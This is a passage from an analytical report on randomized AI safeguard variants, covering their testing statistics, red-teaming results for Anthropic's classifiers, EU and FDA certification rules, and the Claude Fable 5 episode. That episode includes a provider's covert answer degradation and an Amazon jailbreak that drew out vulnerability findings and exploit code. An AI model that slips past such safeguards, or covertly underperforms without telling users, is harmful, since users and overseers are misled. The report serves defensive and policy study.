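With a unique copy, this lookup fails. Because functions have been shuffled and instructions inserted, an address from the crashed copy points to the wrong line or function in the standard symbol file. The padding also makes the server read the wrong places on the stack. So when two users hit the same bug, their reports appear unrelated.

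The vendor could keep a symbol file for every copy, but developers of large open-source projects told Abrath and colleagues that the files were too big for this. The vendor could instead rebuild the crashed copy whenever a report came in, but that would take a lot of computation and require the original build environment on the crash server.

ΔBreakpad sends just enough information to reconstruct the right symbol file:

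1. The vendor builds one standard copy without random changes. It keeps that copy's symbol file and a log of every place where a random choice could have been made.
2. For each unique copy, it uses the seed and the log to predict the symbol file. It compares the prediction with the real one and saves the differences as a patch.
3. It stores the seed and the compressed patch inside the unique copy.
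4. If that copy crashes, it sends both along with the usual crash data.
5. The server repeats the prediction, applies the patch and obtains the exact symbol file. Breakpad's existing tools can then read the crash.

The patch is necessary because a small random change can have side effects that the prediction does not model. Abrath and colleagues tested their method on ARMv7, a processor design used in phones. Its instructions have a fixed length and little room for large numbers. If extra padding makes a distance too large to fit in an instruction, the compiler has to add instructions, which moves the code after them.

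A single error could also make the rest of the prediction wrong. If the real build made one more random choice than the server predicted, the server would use the wrong random number for every later choice. Abrath and colleagues therefore restart the random number generator at each function, with a seed computed from the main seed and the function's name, so that any mismatch stays within one function.

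They tested 18 benchmark programs with eight combinations of compiler settings and 30 sets of seeds. The reconstructed symbol files were equivalent to the real ones, and deliberately triggered crashes produced correct reports. The table gives the overheads for one of the eight combinations.

| Overhead | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Seed and patch, as a share of the program file | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
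| Seed and patch, relative to the stack data in a crash report | 57% | under 1% to 206% |
| Log of possible choices, as a share of the standard symbol file | 10% | 5% to 16% |
| Time to create the patch, as a share of normal build time | 13% | 4% to 42% |
| Time to reconstruct the symbol file, relative to producing a normal stack trace | 15.6 times | 9.1 to 18.5 times |

Storing a seed and patch for each unique copy takes far less space than storing its symbol file. For the program with the biggest symbol file, each copy's file took up about 8.2 megabytes, while the seed and patch averaged 6.7 kilobytes. A million copies would need about 8.2 terabytes of uncompressed symbol files, or 6.7 gigabytes of seeds and patches. The 206% in the table is high because that program has very little data on its stack. No program had to send more than about 7 kilobytes extra.

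The server's extra work is more of a concern. Reconstruction took up to 3.1 seconds per crash, which adds up if a popular program sends many reports. Abrath and colleagues attribute the slowness to their Python prototype and think a tenfold speedup is achievable, but they did not build a faster version.

Patch size depended heavily on the kind of variation. For 17 of the 18 programs, shuffling the functions required only a 4-byte seed. Inserting do-nothing instructions accounted for most of the patch. Abrath and colleagues expect that more drastic changes, such as restructuring a function's control flow, would not suit their method, because the logs would have to be much more detailed and the server would have to reproduce more of the compiler's work. A vendor that wants to support unique copies therefore has a reason to choose changes it can easily replay.

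### When one test suite is enough

Vendors usually put a program through automated tests and trial releases before everyone gets it. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz acknowledge that some vendors may not want to ship copies that have not gone through it all. They respond that simple changes, such as adding do-nothing instructions, rely mainly on well-tested parts of the compiler. For more confidence, a vendor could run its automated tests on several copies.

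This argument depends on the copies behaving identically on legitimate input. *N-Variant Systems* (2006) proposes running several variants of a program on the same input and treating any difference in their behavior as a sign of attack. Its formal model includes a version of this condition, called normal equivalence. If the variants disagreed about ordinary input, the system would raise false alarms.

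Even carefully built copies can break the condition if the program has a memory error. If the program reads past the end of a list, the data there will differ between copies, so one copy may crash while another seems to work. But the bug is in the source code of both, so one correction removes it from all future copies.

Passing the same tests does not prove that two copies of a program are equivalent. In *Automatic Software Diversity in the Light of Test Suites*, Baudry, Allier and colleagues (2015) made variants of six Java programs by deleting, adding or replacing statements at random, and kept those that still passed the original tests. They obtained 24,583 variants, some of which changed statements that hundreds of tests ran. Their earlier work had shown that such variants can produce different results from the original under some conditions. Tests also cover programs unevenly, and in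 one of the six, half of the tested statements ran in only one or two tests.

Safeguard variants are more like Baudry and colleagues' programs than like the output of a diversifying compiler. A provider can retrain a classifier with a new seed and check that it passes the usual tests, but has no general way to prove that the new version will decide every legitimate request as the old one did. The toxicity classifiers in the previous section were similarly accurate but disagreed on many posts.

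A diversified program can stop an exploit by changing a memory address, which legitimate users never notice. A role-play jailbreak, however, exploits how the model interprets language, so it resembles a flaw in a program's logic, which software diversity does not fix. To stop the jailbreak, a safeguard variant usually has to make a different decision about some text, and similar legitimate requests may then get different decisions as well.

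The provider therefore cannot test one variant and apply the results to the rest unless it can show that its variants agree. Suppose it has 100 variants and a suite of 10,000 legitimate requests. If the variants were known to behave identically, 10,000 runs would cover them all, leaving aside repeats for the model's own randomness. Otherwise, full coverage takes a million runs, and even those can show agreement only on the requests in the suite. Testing a sample of variants takes fewer runs but leaves some uncertainty about the rest.

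A provider could avoid some of the repeated testing by, for example, having a fixed classifier approve clearly legitimate requests, such as fixing a typo, before any random variation applies. One set of tests would then cover that classifier for every customer. Requests it did not approve, probably including the vulnerability triage question, would still need tests on different variants.

### Variant identifiers and exact rebuilds

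Two practices from diversified software would still help: recording which variant handled each request, and keeping the means to rebuild that variant exactly.

Abrath and colleagues considered giving each copy an identifier and keeping its patch on the server. They preferred to store the patch in the copy, partly because the vendor would not know when users had deleted old copies and so when it could discard their patches. A hosted provider knows which variants it is using, so this objection mostly does not apply. The identifiers would also need little storage, 16 gigabytes for a billion requests at 16 bytes per identifier.

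If every log and error message included the variant's identifier, engineers would not have to search for the right variant as described in the previous section. A customer who received a false refusal could give the identifier to the operator, who could pass it on to the provider. Responses that aren't blocked need an identifier too, because a jailbreak report usually concerns a request that the safeguard should have blocked.

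An engineer cannot recreate the decision from the identifier alone. The provider would also have to keep the seed, the model and classifier versions, and the settings in force at the time. With per-request randomization, it would need to keep the seed for each request. With rotation, it would have to keep retired variants for as long as it accepted complaints about them.

A seed may not be enough to recreate a variant that is a separately trained model, because the small rounding differences that can change a model's output can also change the result of training. The provider would then have to store the trained model itself, which takes up far more space than a seed. A variant made by choosing among stored classifiers is much easier to recreate.

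Rebuilding also creates a security risk. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz warn that anyone who obtains a program's seed can recreate that copy and prepare an attack on it. They suggest splitting the seed between the user's copy and the vendor's server, so that neither part is enough on its own. A hosted provider can keep the whole seed private. However, if two customers' error messages showed the same identifier, an attacker could learn that they shared a variant, which would help in choosing a target. The provider could instead show a new random reference number for each request and privately record which variant handled it.

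Reports of false refusals would still be harder to group than crash reports. Once ΔBreakpad has translated the addresses, the same crash in different copies produces the same stack trace, so developers can count how many users it affects. A false refusal may occur on only a few variants, so the provider would have to send the request to the other variants to find out how many customers it affects, then check them again after correcting the problem.

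## Testing and certifying many variants

If a safeguard's variants may give different results, the provider has to test more than one of them. The amount of testing needed depends on what the provider wants to claim about the full set.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a variant fails on a share *q* of requests, where a failure can be either a harmful answer or a false refusal. If a tester draws *n* requests at random, the chance of seeing no failures is

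(1 − *q*)^*n*.

When the failure rate *q* is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures falls below 5% at 299 requests. A tester who sees no failures in 299 requests can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under 1%.

Repeating the test on 200 variants takes 59,800 trials, which software can handle. Larsen collected more responses than that to study refusals in four small models.

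The provider could also test a random sample of variants. The same formula applies, with variants in place of requests. If 5% of variants would fail the 299-trial test, the chance that 59 randomly chosen variants all pass is just under 5%. So if all 59 pass, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of variants would pass. This takes 17,641 trials. A sample of 59 is enough no matter how many variants there are. If there are 200, a sample of 47 is enough, because it covers almost a quarter of them.

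Testing a claim about the average across variants takes far fewer trials, only 299 in total, because the tester can draw a new random variant for each request.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Variants tested | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The average failure rate across variants is under 1% | A random one for each trial | 299 |
| At least 95% of variants would pass the 299-trial test | 59 | 17,641 |
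| Each of 200 variants has a failure rate under 1% | 200 | 59,800 |

The average failure rate on harmful requests across variants is a reasonable measure for per-request randomization, since every customer faces the same mix of variants, but it can be badly misleading when variants differ by deployment. If one variant in 200 blocked nothing and the others were perfect, the average would be 0.5%, but every harmful request to the deployment with that variant would get through.

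These tests allow no failures, so they can reject variants that meet the target. A variant that fails on one request in 1,000, a tenth of the target rate, has a 26% chance of failing the test. Even a flawless variant has about a 45% chance of appearing to fail if the judge mislabels one response in 500. The tester can check each apparent failure by hand, or allow one failure per variant, which raises the number of trials required from 299 to 473.

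A provider might also discard the variants that fail and generate new ones until 200 have passed. But a variant with a 1% failure rate still passes about 5% of the time. If every variant had that failure rate, the provider could still get 200 passes by generating about 4,000 variants. A certifier would therefore want to know how many variants the provider rejected.

### What a passing sample leaves open

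Even if all 59 sampled variants pass, one variant in 20 may be weak, or ten in a set of 200. If only two of the 200 are weak, a random sample of 59 misses both about half the time.

Attackers can search for weak variants. If 5% of variants are weak, an attacker with accounts in 14 randomly assigned deployments has about a 51% chance of reaching at least one.

A bigger limitation is that attackers do not choose their inputs at random, and the 1% figure applies to requests drawn in the same way as the test requests. A safeguard can pass 299 trials, or 299,000, and still fail whenever someone uses a particular jailbreak that was not in the test set. The trials give little evidence of how hard that jailbreak is to find.

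Random trials are better suited to measuring false refusals, because a provider can sample legitimate requests from its own traffic. But a 1% limit would be far too loose. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests in a trial on a month of real traffic, so a variant could refuse ten times as many and probably stay under the limit. Showing that a variant's rate is under 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a false refusal, or 599,000 trials for 200 variants.

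### Expert attacks do not scale the same way

Providers use red-teaming, in which experts attack the system as real attackers would, to find out whether a skilled person can break a safeguard. Each additional variant requires more computing time for automated tests and more of the experts' time for red-teaming.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten harmful questions, and none got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, with a mean estimate of 4,720.

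One report looked like a success at first, but the classifier had worked. An error in the deployment software around it let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. A provider that runs many variants through one shared system would need to find an error like that only once, but if each deployment had its own setup, testers would have to check each one.

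The 2026 successor went through several designs. Testers now had eight target questions, and Anthropic counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. In the table, "universal" means the vulnerability worked on all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Reported time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four universal ones |
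| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one universal one |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours |

The production version received about 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Testing 200 variants for as long each would take 347,200 hours, or about 174 years of full-time work. Testing a sample of 59 would take about 51 years. If the provider instead split the 1,736 hours evenly, each of the 200 variants would get less than nine hours, or each of the 59 about 29, and both are less than the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the production version.

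The data are also too sparse to rank designs with much confidence, let alone variants of one design. The production version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but if it were no better than the design with separate classifiers, chance would produce a result this favorable about 15% of the time. That figure assumes that attempts are independent, which human attackers' attempts are not. A clean result from one group of testers also does not prove that a design has no universal jailbreak. No one in the bounty program found one for the two-stage version, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

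*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan further assessment after deployment, and justify the conclusion. A provider with many variants would have to decide at the first step whether its requirement applies to every deployment or only to the average across deployments.

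AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, a hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then models how much misuse that effort would deter.

With variants, the developer would need to estimate both the effort to break the first variant and the extra effort to break another after that. If jailbreaks transfer easily, the extra effort will be close to zero and the variation will add little security. Testers could measure the extra effort without attacking all 200 variants, by breaking one and then timing themselves on two or three more.

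### EU rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires formal assessment of two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second covers AI that is part of a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated under the safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside safety assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties to December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second.

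An assistant that answers the vulnerability triage question probably belongs to neither group, but a tool that ranks job applicants belongs to one of them, even if it runs on the same general-purpose model.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This requirement concerns the level of performance, so it does not obviously demand the same answer to the same input. A randomized safeguard with steady error rates might comply. Per-deployment variants would be harder to defend if some were clearly less accurate than others. Article 15 also covers protection against inputs designed to make a model fail, so a provider could argue that variation helps it comply. These arguments are untested because the duties do not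 apply yet.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider does this check itself for every Annex III area except biometrics, where an outside body is sometimes required. That body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product.

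The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that wants to vary its safeguards would rely on the first part. If the initial assessment describes how the provider generates variants and within what limits, replacing one variant with another looks like a planned change.

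The exception in Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act covers changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, but only for systems that continue to learn after going on sale. A system that draws variants from a fixed generator isn't learning. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also supports a strict reading, because it treats a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance and makes an exception only for learning systems.

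*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) proposes that future EU guidelines list the kinds of change that may affect compliance. Its own list includes reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and changed safety thresholds, and rotating safeguards could involve any of these. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes this paper.

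CERRE also suggests borrowing from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Its factors include whether an update enables new attacks or changes the likelihood of known ones. A new safeguard variant is meant to change which attacks work, and may well stop some while letting others through. Applied literally, this test could make almost every new variant look like a substantial modification unless the original assessment had anticipated it.

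CERRE points out that providers choose how broadly to scope the initial assessment, which determines how much reassessment they face later. If a change requires a new assessment, under EU product guidance the provider can skip tests on anything the change did not affect.

A model provider may change a safeguard without the knowledge of an operator that has built a high-risk product on the model. The Omnibus requires them to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the operator needs to comply. The operator could ask in this agreement for the variant's identifier and for notice before the variant changes.

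### What model providers have to do

Most safeguards against misuse protect general-purpose models, which the rules on substantial modification do not fit well. As CERRE explains, a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a changed version with.

Article 55 covers the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other security breaches. These duties have applied since August 2025.

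Providers can voluntarily sign the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice to show compliance. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to safeguards that are robust enough against jailbreaks and other attacks. They report each model's risks, and how they have addressed them, to the Commission's AI Office, and they update the report if its reasoning no longer holds. This leaves more room for variation than a certificate for a particular version would, but a provider would still have to explain why its weakest variant is robust enough.

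One provision of the Omnibus may matter sooner. From December 2, 2026, the Act will ban certain AI systems that can produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system not intended for this if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. It is not limited to high-risk systems.

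An output that the same prompt produces only 2% of the time probably still counts as reproducible, because a user can keep trying and the provider must take foreseeable misuse into account. Under the preamble, imperfect measures are acceptable if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of the outcome "in each specific case". If safeguards vary by deployment, that wording might prevent a provider from defending a weak variant by pointing to the average across variants.

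Providers must also correct misuse that people report, which is difficult if they can't recreate the variant involved.

### Approving a range of changes

US medical device regulation offers a working example of approval for changes that have not happened yet. Normally, the maker of an AI-enabled device may have to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission before making a significant change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

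1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
3. an assessment of their effects.

The maker can then introduce each change without another submission. For example, a company whose software looks for tumors in scans might plan to retrain it on new images. The plan could specify the test images and the minimum accuracy in advance, and the company would release a retrained version only if it reached that accuracy on those images.

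RegDesk, a regulatory software company, describes an earlier draft of this guidance as setting a "range of FDA-authorized specifications" around the original device. The maker must stay within that range. A change that departs from the plan needs a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr in *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

A safeguard provider could adapt this approach by getting approval for a range of variants and the test each must pass. The FDA guidance allows plans in which devices at different sites change in different ways, which is close to per-deployment variation. But those differences are supposed to suit each device to its site, while safeguard variants differ to confuse attackers and need not improve on one another.

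The number of variants could also be an obstacle. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) reports that the FDA's draft guidance for devices in general recommends "only a limited number" of changes per plan, and that each change must be traceable to the methods for testing it. A plan that described two hundred variants separately would hardly meet that recommendation, but if they all came from one well-defined procedure, they might count as a single kind of change, since the same test would apply to all of them.

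It can be hard to predict which changes will qualify. In one of the FDA's own examples, involving arrhythmia alarms in hospitals, the agency considered a change unsuitable for a plan even though, according to the blog, it posed no apparent new risk. Regulators might find it even harder to agree on limits for safeguards, where a small threshold change can affect who gets an answer.

None of these EU provisions, FDA documents or AISI publications appears to mention safeguards that a provider randomizes on purpose. A certifier would therefore have to choose between two approaches that existing rules support only indirectly.

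### Certifying every variant

The certifier could approve each variant separately. The provider would supply each variant's identifier and its test results on harmful and legitimate requests. The provider would also need a record of which deployment uses which variant. An operator could then see results for the exact safeguard in its product. Running the basic 299-trial test on 200 variants would take 59,800 trials, and a provider that replaced all the variants every month would run about 718,000 trials a year.

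This approach fails for red-teaming because automated tests mostly use known attacks, and finding new ones takes experts. No one can spend 1,736 hours of expert red-teaming on each of 200 variants, so the certificates would rest on automated tests, which are weaker evidence.

The expense would also lead providers to use fewer variants, making an attacker more likely to have the same variant as a victim. Even with six variants, the same 1,736 hours would allow only about 289 hours for each.

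### Certifying the process

Alternatively, the certifier could approve the procedure that generates the variants. It would need to see what can vary, within what limits, and what test each variant must pass before use. The certifier should choose the sample of 59 variants itself, because a provider could pick the best ones. It would also need the seeds to recreate any variant and repeat a test. After approval, the provider would have to report how many variants it rejects and how often customers complain of false refusals, in case the generator starts to behave differently.

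The main difficulty is that the certificate covers the process that generates the variants, while each customer uses one particular variant. A certificate based on 59 passes allows for ten weak variants among 200. A customer with a weak one gets no benefit from the other 190, and attackers will concentrate on the weak ones if they can find them.

Testing every variant automatically before use would answer part of this objection. At 299 trials per variant, this is practical even when the certificate covers the process. It would catch variants that fail often on ordinary test requests, but not those with a weakness that only an expert would find.

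To find those weaknesses, the provider could give its red-teamers several variants and full details of the generator, and ask them for a jailbreak that works on all of them. This would focus their time on flaws that affect every customer. The provider could then automatically replay every jailbreak they find against all 200 variants. This process could still miss a flaw peculiar to a variant the red-teamers never attacked, but that flaw would expose only the deployments that use that variant.

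Certifying the process that generates the variants, and testing every variant, looks more practical than certifying each one separately. It is still a recurring expense, because the results apply only to the generator and model that the certifier examined. A new model or a retrained classifier would require another sample and probably more red-teaming. The four designs in Anthropic's 2026 paper guarded three different models.

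## Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026: hidden safeguards and a disputed jailbreak

Anthropic's customers ran into several of these problems in June 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5. Within three weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it was weakening some answers without notice, reversed that decision, withdrew the model after a reported jailbreak, and prepared to bring it back with a stricter classifier. Nothing suggests that Anthropic varied the model's safeguards at random, but the changes could look much like random variation to a customer, because the same request might get a different response for no apparent reason.

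On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had extra safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for organizations that defend critical software.

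### Weakened answers without notice

Anthropic disclosed another safeguard on page 13 of its *System Card* (2026), a 319-page document on the two models' capabilities and risks. The safeguard applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. When the other new safeguards flagged a request, a weaker model answered it and the user got a notice. With this one, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

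Anthropic has since replaced the original text, but Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted it on his blog. According to that text, Anthropic could change the prompt before the model processed it, use "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or adjust a small number of the model's parameters. In effect, some users would get a different model under the same name, at about twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models.

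Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it worried most about developers willing to break those terms.

The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) gives 0.05% of tasks and credits *Fortune*, but the *Fortune* article, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), gives 0.03% of traffic, so the 0.05% is probably a mistake. Neither figure shows how often the safeguard would act on the wrong request.

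The average also does not show how much the safeguard could affect a few customers. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations used Fable 5 as much as the average organization, about 30% of their traffic would be affected. If they used it ten times as much, about 3% would be.

If 10% of the model's ordinary answers were poor and every weakened answer was poor, the safeguard would account for about 0.3% of a typical customer's poor answers, but about 81% of the poor answers at an organization with 30% of its traffic affected. Customers could not tell which situation they were in, so a team that worked on training systems would have reason to doubt every disappointing answer.

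### The objections and the reversal

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, made this complaint on the day of the release. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that he could not trust the model in his own field, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible filters, even if they were frustrating, but asked why requests about AI research didn't get a visible filter too.

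Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told his followers the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Critics also feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model, since a low score might reflect the safeguard instead of the model's ability, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

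Late on June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic gave in and apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Requests about frontier model development would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user would see a notice every time. Customers using the API, the interface for software, would get a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic explained the tradeoff in a statement to developers, reproduced in Willison (2026). A user who can see when a request triggers a safeguard can keep rewording the request until it doesn't. A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand rewording, which takes time to get right. A hidden one could be aimed more narrowly, so Anthropic could release it quickly and expected it to flag very few harmless requests. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new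 threats.

Like randomizing a safeguard, hiding its decisions makes it harder for an attacker to learn from each attempt and might let a provider manage with a smaller safety margin. But legitimate customers who don't know that the safeguard has acted won't report its mistakes, so the provider loses one of its main ways of finding false positives. Anthropic could have reviewed a sample of flagged requests itself, but nobody outside the company could have checked its claim that there would be very few.

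The safeguards might not have stayed hidden from a determined rival, either. A laboratory that builds language models can test whether suggested code works, or send the same question to several models and compare the answers, which an occasional user is less likely to do.

In a note added on June 11, Lambert praised Anthropic for quickly making the safeguard visible but wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust. This is one person's reaction, but he was among the people the safeguard was most likely to affect, and he had asked for almost exactly this change.

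### What users saw when a filter acted

The visible filters caused a different problem by affecting some users far more than others. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had deliberately made them cautious and that they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. For the time being, most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8. A biologist could therefore expect a fallback nearly every time, while many other users would never see one. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* argues that for a frontier model, who is affected matters more than how often the filters act on average.

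Some fallbacks were hard to predict. On June 10, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was moved to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, since it was already working to reduce such errors. The decision may also have been close enough that chance determined the result. The writer could see from the notice that a fallback had happened, but one user with two results cannot tell these explanations apart.

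The safeguards also caused trouble for independent testers. According to the article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Another test, Agents' Last Exam, shows the effect of fallbacks more directly. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.

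Those three figures imply how often the safeguards acted. If the overall rate is a simple average across tasks, and *x* is the share of tasks diverted, then

22.8(1 − *x*) + 17.6*x* = 22.0,

which makes *x* about 15%. That is roughly three times the upper limit Anthropic gave for sessions, though a benchmark task is not the same thing as a customer's session. The diverted tasks may also have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap of 5.2 points doesn't isolate the effect of switching models.

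The blogger thezvi defends the filters in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Opus 4.8 was still available on its old terms, and Anthropic would not have released the new model without safeguards. In thezvi's view, customers should therefore compare falling back to Opus 5% of the time with using Opus all the time. This answers the complaint that the filters made Fable 5 less useful well, but it doesn't help a developer who has to know in advance which model will handle a request. It also would not have justified the hidden safeguard, since a user who got a weakened answer might have done better with Opus.

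### The Amazon report

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. The only detailed account of the review used here comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting the controls lifted.

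When the review gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic names eight models, the smallest of which is probably its own Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached into its safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless, and had exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models.

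This comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report added little to what an attacker could already do. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because someone else might have used it on a harder target. It also does not show that the safeguard worked, since the safeguard was designed to block these requests and did not. Anthropic and the government could therefore agree on what the model had done and still disagree about how alarming it was.

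Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic expects the model to reveal too little in the remaining cases to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

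Anthropic does not say whether the remaining 1% means that a prompt has a small chance of working on each attempt, which an attacker could exploit by resubmitting it, or that a few wordings always work.

It also gave no figure for the extra harmless coding requests that the new classifier flags. A security team asking the same vulnerability triage question each time could have received an answer on June 11, had no access on June 15, and fallen back to Opus 4.8 on July 1.

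### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed the four-part scale mentioned at the start, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts significantly |
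| Breadth | Helps with a narrow target | Helps with many distinct offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known online |

Anthropic would begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, such as one that attackers were using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It was also setting up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports and a program for outside researchers to submit them.

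Anthropic did not publish scores for the Amazon finding. By its account, weaker models could do the same work, so the finding would score low for capability gain. It would probably score low for breadth too. The account gives little basis for scoring the other two criteria.

A randomized safeguard would complicate the third criterion. Suppose a prompt always gets past a fixed safeguard but gets past a randomized one only a tenth of the time. An attacker would need ten tries on average to get past the randomized one, so the jailbreak would score lower. The lower score makes sense if a person has to rewrite the prompt for each try, but resubmitting the same text takes almost no skill, and a program can do it in seconds. The scale should count human effort separately from automatic retries, or randomization could make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

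If safeguards varied by deployment, a jailbreak's score would also mean little without an estimate of how many deployments it worked on, and the scale doesn't include one.

### If every customer had held a different variant

The Amazon report concerned one model with one set of public safeguards. If each customer had used a different variant, parts of the review would have taken much more work.

| Step | One shared safeguard | A different variant for each customer |
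|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the finding | Use any Fable 5 account | Find and use Amazon's variant |
| Compare with weaker models | Once | Once |
| Work out who is exposed | Every Fable 5 customer | Try the technique on every variant, or estimate from a sample |
| Check the new protection | One classifier | Every variant that receives it |
| Measure the added false positives | One set of harmless requests | The same set on every variant |
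| Get outside confirmation | CAISI tests the old and new safeguards | CAISI tests a sample, or relies on Anthropic's results |

Varying the safeguards would not have weakened the most important part of Anthropic's defense, which was that the outputs were already available from weaker models. That argument depends on what the models can do, not on how Anthropic guards them.

If Amazon's report had not included a variant identifier, reproducing the finding could have taken hundreds of runs. Worse, Anthropic's engineers might have tried the technique on a different variant, seen it fail, and told the government they could not reproduce it. Amazon could have answered, just as truthfully, that the technique worked every time. Such a disagreement is easier to settle with one shared safeguard, because everyone can test the same thing.

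The engineers would also have needed a record of what happened. Anthropic requires all traffic to models in this class to be kept for 30 days, partly to investigate new attacks and reduce false positives. Some customers find this unacceptable. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* cites a report in The Verge that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 for this reason but still let them use other Claude models with no data retention. A provider with many variants would depend on such records even more.

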